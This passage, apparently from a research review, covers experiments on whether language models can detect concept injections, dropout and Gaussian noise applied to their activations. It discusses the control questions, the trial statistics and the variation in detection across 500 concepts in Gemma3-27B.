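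*Latent Introspection* shows that injecting concepts affects a model's answers more when the model is uncertain. The injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. The probability rose by up to 25.8 points on factual questions that the model often gets wrong, and by up to 39.1 points on questions about the injection. In several conditions, it shifted more on the confusing factual questions than on those about the injection. Random vectors had almost no effect on average, which rules out a response to any disturbance but doesn't rule out that concept vectors sway uncertain answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) includes another useful control, a question about whether a different model has received an injection.

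Hahami and colleagues found better evidence in tasks where saying "yes" doesn't help. When they altered one of ten sentences, the model identified it up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The model also identified the more strongly altered of two sentences up to 83% of the time. The researchers swapped the strengths in this test to cancel any preference for the first or second sentence. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers altered later layers. The results come from one model and ten concepts, and measure only the model's next answer.

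### Dropout and Gaussian noise

Concept vectors have meanings, so they can push a model towards related words. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using random changes, which don't push the activations in a consistent direction. Dropout sets each activation to zero with a chosen probability and enlarges the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each activation.

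One study tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. In the first task, researchers altered a model's activations for one of two sentences and asked the model which one. All the models reached about 80% accuracy or better when the change was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

A model might do this by choosing whichever sentence had been altered, regardless of the question. To check, the researchers asked easy comprehension questions, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always chose the altered sentence would be right half the time, but every model stayed above 95% accuracy until the changes became quite strong. The researchers kept the changes below that strength in later tests.

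This rules out a pull strong enough to override an obvious answer, but a weaker one could still affect the model's answer about which sentence changed, where it has little else to go on. A stricter control would be to ask the model a question with no right answer, such as which of the two sentences the researcher thought of first. The same objection applies to the ten-sentence task of Hahami and colleagues.

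The second task used one sentence and asked whether the researchers had altered it. Without any change, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most did so at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. To test for a general tendency to say "yes", Fornasiere and colleagues made the same changes but asked twelve other questions:

- Four had the answer "no", such as whether the sentence was in French. No model said "yes" more than 17.1% of the time, and six of the eight never exceeded 6.4%.
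- Four had the answer "yes", such as whether the sentence was in English. Most models still answered correctly, with a slight decline at the highest strengths.
- Four had no answer the model could know, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. The rate of "yes" varied between models, and the researchers attribute this to the models' prior preferences.

The unanswerable questions are the most informative because they don't strongly favour either answer. They make a general pull towards "yes" a much less likely explanation than it was for Hahami's concept vectors. But the study recorded only the most probable token, so it would miss a pull too weak to change that token.

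In a harder task, the researchers asked which kind of change they had made, noise or dropout. Qwen3-32B nearly always output "dropout", but its rate of correct "noise" answers rose from 4.4% to 14.5% as the noise grew stronger, and its rate of correct "dropout" answers rose from 95.8% to 99.0% as the dropout grew stronger. A growing preference for one word could not produce both increases. The pattern was clearer with the more evenly balanced labels "masking" and "jitter", and it did not appear with any of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". Only one other model, Qwen3.8-27B, became more accurate for both kinds of change as they grew stronger.

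By contrast, eight models in Ferrara's earlier experiment did no better than chance at reporting an intervention. The experiments differed in the type of change, its strength and the question asked, so neither result settles what models can report in general. The later findings also complicate the use of random directions as sham probes, because if a model can detect random noise, a random vector may have a real effect on its answer to "Did anything change?"

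Each test used at least 1,000 trials, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. That figure assumes the trials are independent, although they share 20 prompt templates. It doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing those templates or the twelve control questions. The models had to answer immediately, so the study didn't test their reasoning or behaviour in later turns.

### Repeated trials over many concepts

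A study that injects only a few concepts can give a misleading average, even with many trials for each. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, with 100 trials per concept at temperature 1. The model reported an injection in 38.2% of trials on average, but the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across concepts. It detected 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials and never detected 63 others.

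With 100 trials per concept, sampling noise gives each concept's rate a standard error of at most five points, so most of this spread must come from differences between concepts. The 118 concepts at the two extremes alone imply a standard deviation of more than 20 points. An average over ten randomly chosen concepts would therefore have a standard error of about seven points, even with unlimited trials. Some of the remaining variation comes from the model that judges the answers.

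The trial number in each prompt also affected false detections. The researchers found none with numbers from 1 to 10, but some numbers outside that range reliably caused them. When the prompt contained "Trial 30", the model reported detecting apples.
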